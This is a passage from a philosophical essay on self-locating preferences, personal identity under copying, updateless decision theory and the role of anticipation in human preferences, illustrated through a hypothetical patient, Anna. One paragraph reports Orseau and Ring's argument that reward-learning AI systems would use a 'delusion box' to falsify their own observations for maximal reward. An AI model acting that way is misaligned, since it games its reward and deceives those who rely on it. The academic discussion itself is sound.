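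A defender of Perry can answer that "the woman opposite" means the woman opposite *me*, so the first person was there all along. Cappelen and Dever would say that Anna can speak to the woman without first thinking about her own position on the tram. It is hard to see what would settle this. Nolan considers a related suspicion about his amnesiacs, that D's hope may have the same content as that of a bad logician who wishes D ill and hopes that D isn't D, and that reporting the two hopes in the same words would be merely misleading. He replies that D is still in a distinctive psychological state, which moves him to act differently, however its content is best described.

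If Cappelen and Dever are right, Anna's self-interest may just be concern for Anna Lind, thought of in one of the many ways Anna can think of her. Her self-interest would then be easier to restate without the first person. But a way of thinking of someone still has to pick out one person, which is difficult when there are two candidates.

### Preferences that never needed an "I"

Lewis took the opposite approach and treated every preference as self-locating. On his theory, to want the Axis to have lost the Second World War is to want to be someone who lives in a world where the Axis lost. He noted that this makes a saintly crusader, who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, rather like a snob who wants to live in a better part of town. He thought the comparison improved the snob's standing more than it hurt the crusader's.

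Nolan thinks the comparison is wrong, because people also have preferences about worlds in which they don't exist. He would much rather his parents had lived happily without children than been tortured to death by kidnappers six months before his conception, though he exists in neither world. Lewis's theory can't rank these worlds for him, because it assigns values only to positions he might occupy. It also can't represent someone's wish never to have been born, because that isn't a wish to occupy a position in any world.

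A natural objection is that this makes no difference to anything Nolan does, since he exists in every world he can bring about. Nolan replies that people want to understand their minds as well as predict behaviour, and that it matters to them whether the crusader really resembles the snob. He also suspects that the two would behave differently. If offered the chance never to meet anyone poor or uneducated, someone who wants only to be in a world without poverty seems likelier to accept than someone who wants there to be no poverty. Nolan admits that this is a hunch about how desires tend to go together.

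His examples about parents and the war are convincing without it, and they show that there is a limit to what a person could lose by giving up the first person. Nolan wants his loved ones to flourish even in a world where he never existed. If Anna's wish for Leo is like that, it already has the form u(w) and needs no translation. But this doesn't help with her wish to avoid the drill. Nolan notes that a theory on which every preference is impersonal would escape his objection to Lewis, but would have to deal with the cases that led philosophers to self-locating preferences.

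### Replacing "I" with a description

To translate a self-locating preference, we start with a description that fits exactly one person at one time in each world, and call that position d(w). We then define a new function v(w) = u(d(w), w), which is impersonal but ranks worlds by how things go for whoever fits the description. For Anna's root canal, "the woman registered as Anna Lind, at nine tomorrow morning" works as long as she knows that it fits her.

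Some preferences seem hard to restate without the first person. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host assigned them the most comfortable chair but won't take it themselves. Ferrante (2008), in *"Chooser dependant" preferences, and attitudes de se*, supposes that the guest is Sen. He thinks that Sen would clearly be happier with "the 1998 Nobel prize winner in economics takes the chair" than with "I take the chair", although at this party both describe the same event. Ferrante therefore wants to use Lewis's theory to include the chooser in the content of the preference. The example is less of a problem than it looks, because Sen knows that he won the prize. His reluctance could be restated as an impersonal preference that Amartya Sen not help himself to the best chair, and he would still sit somewhere else.

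The recipe fails in two situations. If nobody fits the description, d(w) and v(w) are undefined. This is Nolan's problem again, and Anna can solve it by deciding separately how much she values worlds without her. If two people fit, she has to decide how to combine them.

Suppose that a machine will either leave Anna as one person with a welfare of 8 or turn her into two people with a welfare of 5 each, both of whom remember her childhood and answer to her name. If v uses the average welfare of everyone who fits the description, one Anna is better, by 8 to 5. If it uses the sum, two are better, by 10 to 8. Her old preference doesn't favour either rule, because exactly one person has fitted the description until now, so the average and the sum have always been equal. Anna would arrive at the average if she thought she had an even chance of waking up as either person, and at the sum if she counted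 both lives as fully hers.

In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, wanted the average welfare of his future copies to be as high as possible, because he felt that a hundred copies having exactly the same nice experience amounted to one nice experience. Once he was one of the copies, he would care only about himself, unless he was about to be deleted or merged. Measuring welfare in chocolate bars, he applied these preferences to a version of Yudkowsky's lottery in which the ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and the machine makes a trillion copies of a winner.

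Suppose that everyone who wakes up after the draw can give up one bar and get two back if they have won. Before the draw, Armstrong thinks he will almost certainly lose. If he loses, the deal takes a bar from him, and in the one case in a million where he wins, it raises the average by only one. So he would pay to stop his future selves from getting the offer. But after the copying, before he has seen the result, he counts copies and is nearly certain that he has won, so he accepts. Someone could charge him to cancel the offer and then charge him again to restore it. Armstrong concluded that his intuitions were "terminally wrong".

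One reader found the reversal harmless and compared it to knowing that a nervous breakdown is coming. A man who expects to believe, for an hour, that he is about to die might sensibly pay somebody now to make a good trade for him, because he knows he will turn it down himself. The comparison is partly fair, since people who are about to lose information often have reason to commit themselves in advance. But each of Armstrong's copies also stops caring about the average, and losing information doesn't explain that change.

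Another reader asked why Armstrong hadn't used the sum. In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma III*, he applies the only method that satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking assumptions. It adds up the copies' personal welfare, averages their impersonal concerns so that having more copies doesn't multiply them, and makes all the copies altruistic towards each other. By this method, two Annas at 5 each are better than one at 8, but consistency requires that neither Anna be selfish towards the other any more.

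The sum also assumes that each copy can have whatever the original wanted. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a man planning the morning after he is copied. He looks forward to a six-kilometre run, which both copies can go on, and then to putting on the tie that Maria gave him in San Pedro, which only one copy can do because there is only one tie.

### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Armstrong started with someone who was already selfish and asked how their preferences should spread across copies. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai asked how an agent could be selfish in the first place. He found three possible designs:

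- **Values fixed by perception.** The agent cares about what it perceives. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that predicts its own future observations and tries to get the best ones.
- **Values fixed by a built-in description.** The agent has an unchanging preference about the world, and its makers included a description of the agent detailed enough to pick it out.
- **Values that narrow.** The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

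The built-in description is the earlier recipe with a description that is fixed at the start. An agent with this design has a preference of the form u(w), and it can treat copies differently as long as it settles how in advance. The individual it looks after can even be someone other than itself. Anna's written rule about her dental treatment has much the same structure. Dai thought the design didn't fit humans, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

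Under the narrowing design, which may be the least familiar, Anna would start by caring about everybody. When she sees that she is in a hospital, she stops caring about people who aren't in one, and when she sees a window on her left, she stops caring about patients whose window is on their right. After enough observations, she cares only about herself, although her preferences never contained a description of Anna Lind.

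### Paying the counterfactual mugger

Dai compared these designs using counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, posed in 2009. A completely reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks Anna for $100. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, so the predictor is asking for the money.

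If Anna reasons from where she is now, she should refuse. The coin won't change, so paying means losing $100 for nothing. But if someone had asked her before the toss which policy she would like to have, she would have compared these two:

- Pay after tails: ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.
- Refuse after tails: ½ × $0 − ½ × $0 = $0.

Under updateless decision theory, she should pay. An agent that follows the theory starts with a probability P(w) for each possible world and a value for how each world would go under each policy. For each policy, it multiplies each world's probability by its value and adds up the results, then follows the policy with the highest total. When it later sees that the coin landed tails, it does what the policy specifies for tails, without reducing the probability of heads to zero and recalculating. *Another attempt to explain UDT* illustrates this with Sleeping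 Beauty, who can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday when she wakes up. Until she learns which day it is, she treats herself as being all her copies at once.

An agent whose values depend on perception refuses to pay, at least if it works like AIXI. A comment under Dai's post makes this easy to see by giving the agent just two possible environments, one for heads and one for tails, each with a probability of ½. After the agent sees tails, the tails environment has a probability of 1, and in that environment paying only loses money. (Other commenters doubted that full AIXI has a definite answer here. It considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer could run AIXI, so it can't find itself in any of the worlds it considers.)

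The narrowing agent refuses for a different reason. Dai assumed that it follows a form of updateless decision theory, so it still gives heads a probability of ½. But after seeing tails, it stops caring about the version of itself that saw heads. It therefore gives no value to the $10,000 that version would receive, and paying is worth −½ × $100 = −$50. Before the toss, the same agent cared about both versions and wanted to pay. A selfish agent of either design that knew about the toss in advance would choose to change itself into one that pays, so neither design is reflectively consistent.

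The mugging doesn't show that selfishness is to blame, though. As one of Dai's readers pointed out years later, updating on the coin toss leads an agent with impersonal values to refuse to pay too. Suppose Anna wants the money only for a children's hospital. If she updates on seeing tails, she will still refuse, because she now believes she is in a world where paying costs the hospital $100.

Dai's copying case isolates the selfish part better. One copy can either have one unit of pleasure or give two units to the other copy. A chooser who cared about both copies equally would give the two units even if she had updated on all her observations. Only a chooser who cares about *her own* pleasure breaks the earlier plan. Dai offered this case to a reader who doubted that counterfactual mugging has a right answer, and he later said he wasn't totally sure himself that updateless decision theory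 gets the mugging right. He suspected that the intuition in favour of refusing is closely connected to selfishness, so nobody can be confident about that intuition before understanding selfishness.

### A pointer instead of a description

Nesov thought Dai had ruled out the built-in description for humans too quickly. A selfish brain doesn't need to contain a description of its owner if it can point to them. He compared this to a file's disk address stored in a computer's memory. The address would lead to different data if someone copied it to another computer, but it works on its own computer, even if someone moves that computer to another room. Similarly, a brain could value whichever individual it is in, and that person could fill in the details later from memory or by observing their own behavior.

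This answers Dai's worry about birth. A newborn can have a pointer without any information about who it is, and evolution could give every baby the same one. Another of Dai's readers found this even less mysterious, since people are connected only to their own nervous systems and feel only their own pains.

However, it is less clear that a pointer gives Anna the reflective consistency that made the built-in description attractive. Suppose someone duplicates Nesov's computer, including its disk. Both computers now have the same address, but on each it leads to the file on that computer's own disk. Similarly, if Anna's values contain a pointer and the machine copies her as A and B, each copy's pointer will lead to that copy. Each will favour herself, so A will break the plan that Anna made for both of them.

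Anna could avoid this by following the pointer once, before the copying, and keeping the result. She would find a particular woman in a particular bed at nine o'clock on Monday, and could decide to value whoever continues that woman's life. A and B would both inherit this preference, which would cover them both. But she would then have a fixed description, and would have used the pointer only to write it. She would also still have to choose between the average and the sum.

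### Freezing and rewinding

Dai thought that an agent with narrowing values would foresee them narrowing further and would want to prevent this. By its present values, its best option is to change into an agent with a fixed preference that contains a copy of those values, which would keep its selfishness at its current level.

For Anna, the result depends heavily on when she freezes her values. If she does it before the machine copies her, A and B will agree about everything, including which of them should suffer if one has to. If each copy freezes her own values an hour after the copying, A will always prefer one unit of pleasure for A to two for B, and B will always prefer one for B to two for A. The idea of freezing gives no reason to choose one moment over another, except that at any given moment, a person judging by her current values will prefer to freeze those.

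Humans have another option, because they can also judge their way of deciding by a standard outside it. Dai thinks this standard is something more mysterious, which he calls "normativity" or "philosophy". A person might look back and conclude that the narrowing of their concern was a mistake. If Anna can't find a reason why seeing a window on her left should have made her care less about patients who have it on their right, she may want to return to her earlier values. But the same question applies to every earlier observation, and if she undoes all the changes they caused, she cares about everyone again and isn't selfish at all.

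This argument against selfishness is more specific than Śāntideva's because it relies on how Anna became selfish, not on whether she has an enduring self. It is also easier to resist, because it requires that people began with concern for everyone and then lost most of it. Dai only suggested that humans might work this way, or might once have done so. One of his readers sketched a different history based on child psychology, in which babies first learn what a person is and then learn to care about themselves and others at different rates, depending on how strongly they pick up other people's feelings. Self-concern grows faster because a feeling is usually weaker when a baby picks it up from someone else. If that is roughly right, Anna has no lost altruism to restore, and rewinding her values would take her back to a baby who cared about nobody in particular.

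Dai also mentioned that people could keep their current way of making decisions, even though it is inconsistent. A person might value not having too alien a decision theory. Dai didn't know which option to choose, and concluded that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

### From preferences back to anticipation

The proposals so far start with a selfish person and try to remove the "I". In *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*, Armstrong proposed the reverse, working out what a person anticipates from what they prefer. If Anna is about to go through a complicated series of copyings and mergers, she should ask how many chocolate bars a certain future person would have to get before she would give up one bar now, rather than whether she feels vaguely connected to that person. If the answer is two, she values that person's welfare half as much as her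 own at present. Armstrong argued that there is nothing more to find out, because anticipation is already part of her preferences.

The idea came from a case with two identical copies, one of whom is about to die. If Armstrong were one of the copies, he would certainly give up a bar now so that the survivor could have two, but he wouldn't do so for a stranger. He reaches this answer without having to decide whether he would "really" be the survivor.

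*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) is Armstrong's more formal treatment of problems like this. It seeks the correct decision without first assigning probabilities to who one is, and concludes that the decision depends on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other. For example, a fair coin toss decides whether Anna stays one person (heads) or a machine turns her into two (tails). Everyone who wakes up can buy, at price x, a ticket that pays €1 if the coin landed tails. The two Annas are exactly alike, so they will make the same choice.

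If Anna wants the highest total for everyone who wakes up, buying is worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x), which is positive when x is below ⅔. If she wants the highest average, buying is worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), which is positive when x is below ½. In both cases she believes the coin is fair, and only how she values copies differs. An observer who saw only what she was willing to pay might think she gave tails a probability of ⅔ in the first case and ½ in the second.

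This makes the disagreement clearer, since two people who disagree about what to anticipate may turn out to disagree about what they want. But the chocolate test probably doesn't measure anticipation. Anna would happily give up a bar so that Leo could have one, though she doesn't anticipate tasting his. Armstrong saw this problem and suggested using a competitive game, in which people want to win and not to let others win. That helps only if Anna already knows which future players count as her.

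Anna also needs a way to set her price. Most people would imagine whether they were going to taste the chocolate. If Anna does that, she needs anticipation to find out her preferences, so she can't use them to replace it. If she has given up anticipating, she has to set the price some other way. One of Armstrong's readers complained that updateless decision theory requires people to have preferences about whole universes, including whether an additional copy of them with slightly inferior chocolate would make them better or worse off. The reader thought this mostly hid the problem. Dai replied that he had never hidden this, and had himself written that the theory turns puzzles about personal identity into ethical problems.

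### What remains unsolved

In September 2023, Dai listed self-locating values first among seven open problems in decision theory. Updateless decision theory avoids the conflict between Anna and her copies only because its utility function can't refer to an "I". People seem to have values that do, and the theory includes no method for handling those values. As far as Dai knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the seven problems.

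Some of the people who discussed this with Dai thought there was less to solve. One argued that the dispute is about values. An updateless agent cares about all its copies, an ordinary selfish agent cares only about the copy it finds itself to be, and calling either more rational is mostly a matter of words. Dai accepted much of this but not the conclusion, because the ordinary agent would change itself into something else if it could. That gives Anna a reason to rethink her values before she is copied, but the reason has less force afterwards. A, who made no commitment and has the button in front of her, can still say that she values only what happens to her.

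A researcher working on a mathematical theory of learning agents compared selfish copies to someone who always plans to start saving next month. In both cases, versions of one person disagree, and a rational agent should be able to resolve the disagreement by negotiating. In this researcher's theory, agents that care only about their own observations end up valuing all their copies equally. But the theory also puts an awkward restriction on what an agent can care about. One way to accommodate the restriction is to accept that only the best-off copy matters, which the researcher didn't like at all. By that rule, one Anna at 8 is better than two at 5, and adding a third who was in agony would make things no worse. Dai still thought that most of his problems were unsolved.

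In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) studied the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketched some basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Results like these could reassure Anna that once she settles on a preference of the form u(w), she won't later want to decide differently. She would still have to choose the preference, and her old wish not to feel the drill is compatible with using the sum, the average or the best-off copy.

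## Which of a person's preferences depend on anticipation?

Anna has to restate a preference only if she framed it in terms of what she would experience. In his 2010 comment on rwallace's story about the 99 copies, Vladimir Nesov claimed that a "huge chunk" of human preference is framed this way. He also thought that people aren't wired to consult the underlying preference directly.

His claim has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, Anna uses anticipated experience only to keep track of things she wants for other reasons, as a driver uses a fuel gauge. If she stopped anticipating, she would lose a convenient way to track those things but would still want them. On the strong reading, she wants the experience itself, so she would have no other reason for her preference if she stopped anticipating. To tell the readings apart, we need cases where someone can have only the experience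 or only the thing it tracks.

### Wanting things other than experiences

In his 1973 paper on the Makropulos case, Bernard Williams distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from desires that give a person a reason to stay alive, which he called categorical. Suppose Anna is wondering whether to go on living. Many of her desires are conditional. For example, she wants her teeth not to hurt if she is going to be alive, but this gives her no reason to stay alive. If she wants to bring up Leo, that desire is categorical, because she has to stay alive to do it.

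The paper takes its name from Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has used an elixir to remain forty-two for three hundred years. She is cold and bored, and eventually refuses to take more of the elixir. Williams thought that everything that could mean something to a woman of her character had already happened to her. She would presumably still have disliked a toothache, but that wasn't enough to make her want to go on living.

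The desires that depend most obviously on anticipation, such as Anna's wish to avoid the drill, are often conditional. But a categorical desire can also be for an experience, such as wanting to live another year to see Patagonia. So Williams's distinction shows that people have reasons to live besides comfort, but not that those reasons are unrelated to experience.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a more direct test. Nozick imagines that neuroscientists can give you any experiences you like while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody outside needs you. Nozick expected people to refuse because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of doing so. If Anna wanted only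 good experiences, she should accept.

Most people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. In a 2014 paper, Dan Weijers reported that roughly five in six participants declined a version of the offer. But people might refuse for reasons that have little to do with caring about contact with reality, such as distrust of the machine or reluctance to give up the life they have.

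Felipe De Brigard (2010) therefore reversed the case, asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could either stay or go back to their real life. Nearly nine in ten chose to stay when told that in reality they were in prison. Just under half stayed when told nothing about their real life, and half stayed when told they were really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco. If contact with reality were as important to people as Nozick thought, far more of the students should have chosen the life in Monaco. De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever one already has.

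This weakens Nozick's argument, but it doesn't support the opposite view, that people want only experiences. The artist's life is presumably at least as pleasant as a student's, yet half the students turned it down. Some of them may dislike change. Others may be attached to the particular people they know, even after hearing that those people were part of a program. Neither group seems to be choosing the best available experiences.

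Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the question. His participants read about a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half outside it without noticing the switches, and who had enjoyed himself mostly in the machine. Asked what was best for the stranger, leaving aside his family and friends, a slight majority chose the machine. But this version also changes whose life is at stake. People may want reality for themselves but settle for pleasant experiences for a stranger, or they may judge what is best for somebody by how he will feel. The wording also matters. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that about half of their participants would take a pill with effects like the machine's, while fewer than a third would plug into the machine.

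These surveys suggest that many people want something besides experience, though there are limits to what they would give up for it. What they want may still involve themselves. Someone who refuses the machine because she wants to *really* write the novel has a self-locating preference, which another novelist couldn't satisfy. She could keep that preference even if she stopped anticipating the pleasure of writing.

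Sotala describes a similar choice in artificial intelligence. In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring argued that many systems that learn from reward would use a "delusion box" if they could, altering their own observations so that they always received the maximum reward. Bill Hibbard replied that designers could avoid this by having a system calculate value from its model of the world, as people seem to do when they care about their mothers or their food. Sotala thinks humans are about halfway between the two designs. For example, a person who works from home may know that many people on the internet admire them, but this doesn't help much if they never feel respected in daily life.

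### Savouring and dread

Anticipation can also create preferences. In standard economic theory, people want good things as soon as possible and bad things as late as possible. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 30 students how much they would pay now for a kiss from a film star of their choice, or to avoid an electric shock, after various delays. On average, they valued a kiss in three days at 1.78 times an immediate one, and a kiss in ten years at 0.64 times. They would pay 1.84 times as much to avoid a shock in ten years as to avoid an immediate one. Yet they discounted gains and losses of money in the usual way.

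The sample was small and the kisses were hypothetical. The figure for three days has a standard error of almost 0.5, so it is weak evidence by itself. But Loewenstein found the same pattern with more ordinary events. When he asked 37 people how much they would need to be paid now to clean a hundred hamster cages, they wanted $30 on average to do it within a week and $37 to do it in a year. Only two asked for less when the job was further away. In another set of answers, 84% chose dinner at a fancy French restaurant next weekend over the same dinner this weekend.

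Loewenstein explains this by adding the pleasure of savouring, or the pain of dread, to the value of the event. For a very brief event, his model comes to roughly

V(T) = v·e^(−rT) + v·α·(e^(−rT) − e^(−δT)) / (δ − r).

Here v is the value of the event if it happens now, and T is the delay. The person discounts the future at rate r. The number α measures how vividly they can imagine the event, and δ measures how quickly their anticipation weakens as the event gets further away. The first term is the value of the event itself, and the second adds up the savouring or dread during the wait.

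Suppose a pleasure is worth 100 to Anna, and that per day r is 0.01, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.2. These are invented figures, but they show how the model works:

| Delay | Value of the event | Value of anticipating it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 days | 97 | 22 | 119 |
| 10 days | 90 | 41 | 131 |
| 60 days | 55 | 29 | 84 |

Anna does best if she waits about ten days. If the event is a root canal, all the numbers are negative, and ten days is about the worst delay she could choose. She would rather put it off for two months than have it now, but if she has to have it within six weeks, she wants it at once. Loewenstein noticed that people often treat dental visits this way, putting them off for as long as they can and then asking for the first available appointment when a reminder card arrives.

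If α is zero, the second term disappears, and Anna always wants pleasures now and pains later. The pain itself is still in the first term. So in this model, she wants to get the root canal over with only because of anticipation, but she would want to avoid the pain even without it. Loewenstein assumed this when he wrote the event and the anticipation as separate terms. Nesov could reply that people have to imagine the event to know how bad it is, and so what to put in the first term.

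Savouring a future pleasure can even keep a person from enjoying it when the time comes. Loewenstein mentions children who hoard their Halloween sweets until the sweets go stale. If it made sense on Monday to save the sweets until Friday, it seems to make just as much sense on Friday to save them a few days longer. He thinks people usually stop putting a pleasure off because they can savour it only if they believe they will carry out their plan to have it. A child who has already put off eating the sweets twice may no longer be able to look forward to them.

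Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended this approach to uncertain events in 2001. In their model, people care about what happens and also about the hope or anxiety they feel before they find out. Caplin and Leahy showed that this can make people's choices inconsistent over time, and they used the model to study the prices of risky assets. For example, Anna may want to keep her savings somewhere safe because she would worry about shares all year. On the last day of the year, with the worrying behind her, she may prefer to gamble on shares, even though she has learned nothing new about them. Copying A changed her mind about the button in much the same way.

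Some people will accept more pain to shorten the wait for it. For *Neurobiological substrates of dread* (2006), Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned people's brains while they waited for electric shocks to the foot. The participants also chose between shocks, such as 90% of their maximum voltage after three seconds or 60% after 27 seconds. According to *Study Points to a Solution for Dread*, a news report on the experiment, 23 people, the "mild dreaders", wanted the shortest wait for a given voltage but wouldn't take a stronger shock to get it. The other nine, the "extreme dreaders", always took the stronger shock if it came sooner. Activity in part of the brain's pain network rose at a different rate in the extreme dreaders than in the mild dreaders during the wait, even when they had no decision to make.

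Extreme dread may not be that unusual. *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* reports that 26 of 33 participants preferred to have the same shock sooner and would accept more pain to avoid waiting. People also chose to have imaginary dental appointments sooner. In these experiments, someone who felt no dread would have suffered less, both while waiting and from the shock they chose.

The pleasure of savouring does not seem to make up for the pain of dread, at least about money. Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, used 17 years of a British household survey covering 13,969 people. When people expected to be worse off financially in a year's time, they scored 0.58 points lower on a 36-point scale of psychological well-being than when they expected no change. When they expected to be better off, they scored only 0.09 points higher, so dread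 was about six times as strong as savouring. Both effects were weaker than people's reactions to changes that had already happened, which were a fall of 1.06 points after a loss and a rise of 0.52 after a gain.

Low spirits could also make people pessimistic about money, so dread may not explain all of the 0.58 points. The questionnaire was designed to detect distress, so it may pick up dread better than pleasant daydreams. But if the comparison is even roughly right, losing these feelings would reduce an average person's misery more than their pleasure.

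Dread may also be connected to how much people favour themselves. *Social discounting of pain*, a 2020 paper, examined how quickly people's concern about someone else's pain falls as that person becomes less close to them. The paper predicted that people who choose to have their own pain sooner would be more altruistic, since they seem to be doing their future selves a kindness. It found instead that stronger dreaders cared less about the pain of people who weren't close to them. This is only a correlation, but it hints that a person who lost their dread might also find it easier to stop giving themselves priority.

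### Pain in the past

Dread disappears once the pain is over, even if the pain was as bad as expected. Parfit used a hospital case to show how much difference this makes, and *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty 2015) gives a version of it. Anna wakes up in hospital and can't remember yesterday. The nurse has mixed up the records, so Anna knows only that she either had a painful four-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people in her place would hope to have had the four-hour operation, although this would mean three more hours of pain over their lives.

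Anna's preference is an example of what philosophers call future bias, which is preferring one's pains to be in the past and one's pleasures in the future, even when that means more pain or less pleasure overall. She couldn't have this preference if she cared only about how the world goes, because a world in which Anna Lind has four hours of pain doesn't get better when the four hours are over.

David Brink suggested that people want their pain to be past because anticipating pain is itself painful, and said his own intuition faded when he set aside the pain of anticipation. If he is right, someone who couldn't anticipate would be glad to hear that they were having the shorter operation tomorrow.

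But people show a similar bias about pain they can't anticipate as their own. Dougherty cites Caspar Hare's discovery that people are future-biased about others who are close by, though not about those far away. If Leo were the patient and Anna were sitting by his bed, she would probably hope that his operation was over, even if it had been the longer one. Some kind of dread may be involved, but she can dread his suffering without expecting to feel it herself.

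Brink also thought that the bias applied only to pleasure and pain, so he might prefer a small disgrace in the future to a larger one in the past. Preston Greene, Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and James Norton tested this assumption in experiments published in 2021. People showed the expected bias about their own pleasures and pains, but they weren't consistently neutral between past and future about other kinds of events, or about events in other people's lives. Whether an event was good or bad, whose it was, and whether it involved pleasure or pain all made some difference. This counts against explaining the whole bias by anticipated sensations. But anticipation is hard to rule out altogether, because someone who thinks about a future disgrace may well imagine how it will feel.

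In an earlier series of experiments, Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2008) found that people wanted about twice as much money for five hours of dull data entry next month as for the same work last month. The difference seemed to come from stronger feelings about the future, but it disappeared when each person considered both jobs, which suggests that people didn't think it was justified.

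Dougherty thinks future bias is irrational because it changes how much people will give up for a pleasure, or to avoid a pain, once the experience is over. He imagines a woman, Victoria, who counts five past minutes of pleasure as equal to one future minute. She goes to a restaurant that asks guests to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. Beforehand, she expects 50 minutes of pleasure, values each at $1, and takes out $50. Afterwards, the 50 minutes are worth only as much to her as 10 future ones, so she leaves $10.

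She also comes to regret good decisions. Suppose a tidy lawn is worth 15 to her, the pleasure of an hour's sunbathing is worth 10, and the pain of an hour's mowing is worth -10. Before the hour begins, sunbathing is worth 10 to her and mowing 5, so she sunbathes. Afterward, she divides the pleasure and the pain by five but still values the lawn at 15. Sunbathing is now worth 2 and mowing 13, and she wishes she had mowed. In earlier work, Dougherty argued that a future-biased person who also dislikes risk will accept a series of insurance deals that leave her poorer and no better off in any way.

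Dougherty's solution is for Victoria to settle on one price for the meal, based only on how good it is. But if a minute of pleasure is worth exactly $1 to her whether it is past or future, then a past minute is worth as much to her as a future one, because preferences should be transitive. So to fix her prices in this way, she would have to give up her future bias.

Someone who likes being future-biased can deny that the price should stay the same. After the meal, Victoria is no longer deciding whether to eat it, so perhaps she has no reason to value it as she did when she was deciding. Dougherty mainly relies on how people already make such decisions. Caruso's results partly support him. People price past and future events differently when they consider only the past or only the future, but not when they see the two side by side.

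If anticipation helps sustain future bias, Anna might lose some of that bias by giving up anticipation. She would be less relieved to learn that a long operation was already over. This seems a small loss, since she can't move an operation into the past however much she wants to.

### Eight things Anna wants

Suppose Anna wants to avoid tomorrow's pain and to be a good mother to Leo. She has also booked a week by the sea, is writing a book, and has promised a neighbour that she will feed his cat. And she wants to find out whether her grandfather informed on his friends to the secret police, though she expects to dislike the answer.

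The table shows which of eight preferences Anna would keep, rebuild or lose if she gave up the further-fact belief, the role of anticipation in her choices, the priority she gives her own future, or the ability to imagine that future from the inside.

| Preference | No further-fact belief | No role in choice | No priority | No capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding tomorrow's pain | Kept | Rebuilt | Rebuilt | Rebuilt |
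| Looking forward to a holiday | Kept | Rebuilt | Lost | Lost |
| Not dying | Rebuilt | Rebuilt | Rebuilt | Rebuilt |
| Leo's happiness | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Finishing her book | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Keeping her promise | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Being loved | Kept | Rebuilt | Rebuilt | Kept |
| Learning the truth | Kept | Kept | Rebuilt | Kept |

Anna would probably still want to avoid the root canal after she stopped believing in a further fact about personal identity, since Parfit went on minding his own future pain. If she stopped deciding by what she would experience, her rule about sparing Anna Lind pain could still give her a reason to avoid it. If she stopped giving her own pain priority over other people's, she would still ask for sedation, because it costs little and nobody is better placed to arrange it. If she couldn't imagine the drill, she could rely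 on knowing that root canals hurt. She might no longer care about getting it over with quickly, though.

Anna's preference for a holiday is easier to lose than her preference for sedation. She can't savour a week by the sea if she can't picture being there, although she might still want to go. Even if she can picture it, she might no longer have a good enough reason to pay for it. If her enjoyment counts for no more than anyone else's, the money would nearly always do more good for someone else. Sedation is cheap enough to be worth paying for even on that view. If the only change were that she stopped deciding by what she would experience, she could adopt a rule of booking Anna Lind's holidays a few weeks ahead, so that she has time to look forward to them.

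Anna's preferences about Leo's happiness, the book and the promise don't seem to depend on anything she will experience. She probably wouldn't take a pill that made her think Leo was happy if he was really miserable. She owes it to her neighbour to feed the cat, whether or not she will enjoy it. The book is slightly more complicated, because she may want to write it herself. That is a preference about herself, but she could have it without imagining how finishing will feel.

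The preference for being loved is partly about experience, as Sotala's example of the person working from home suggests. Anna can feel loved this evening without picturing tomorrow, so she would keep this preference if she lost the capacity to anticipate. But she often decides whom to see by imagining how the evening will feel, and she would instead have to use something like a record of which friends do her good. Without the priority on her own happiness, she could still want Leo to love her because of what they are to each other.

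Anna's wish to know about her grandfather can't be a wish for a pleasant experience, since she doesn't expect one. If she gave her own future no extra weight, she might be just as content for her sister to find out. But in practice one of them has to go to the archive, and it may as well be Anna.

### Where the table is open to dispute

Not dying is probably the most important of the eight preferences, and people could reasonably disagree with every entry in its row. Parfit thought that false beliefs about identity strengthen the fear of distant death. *So It Goes* quotes a passage in which he compares his life before he changed his mind to a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and says that the walls disappeared when he did. He seems to have lost some of his wish to go on, and not to have missed it. Anna could rebuild much of her wish to go on from her categorical desires, because somebody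 has to bring up Leo, and she is the person who will love him and know what he needs.

But some people want to live mainly to have more experiences of their own, rather than to get something done. A successor who finished their work wouldn't satisfy that wish. The forum member who told Dai that the switch would be a kind of death may have been like this. For such a person, "lost" would be a fairer entry than "rebuilt", at least if they gave up the priority.

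Whether Anna can still look forward to her holiday without the further-fact belief depends on what anticipation involves. If anticipating the holiday requires her to assume that a further fact makes her the woman on the beach, she has to give it up. On Weber's account, she only has to assume phenomenal continuity, so she can still look forward to the holiday.

The extreme claim casts doubt on the entry for tomorrow's pain in the same column, because if the claim is true, Anna would keep her preference about the pain but lose its justification. Promises raise a milder version of the problem. Parfit thought a commitment may bind a person less when they have few psychological connections to the person who made it. This hardly matters for a promise to feed a cat on Tuesday, but it might for a promise Anna made at twenty.

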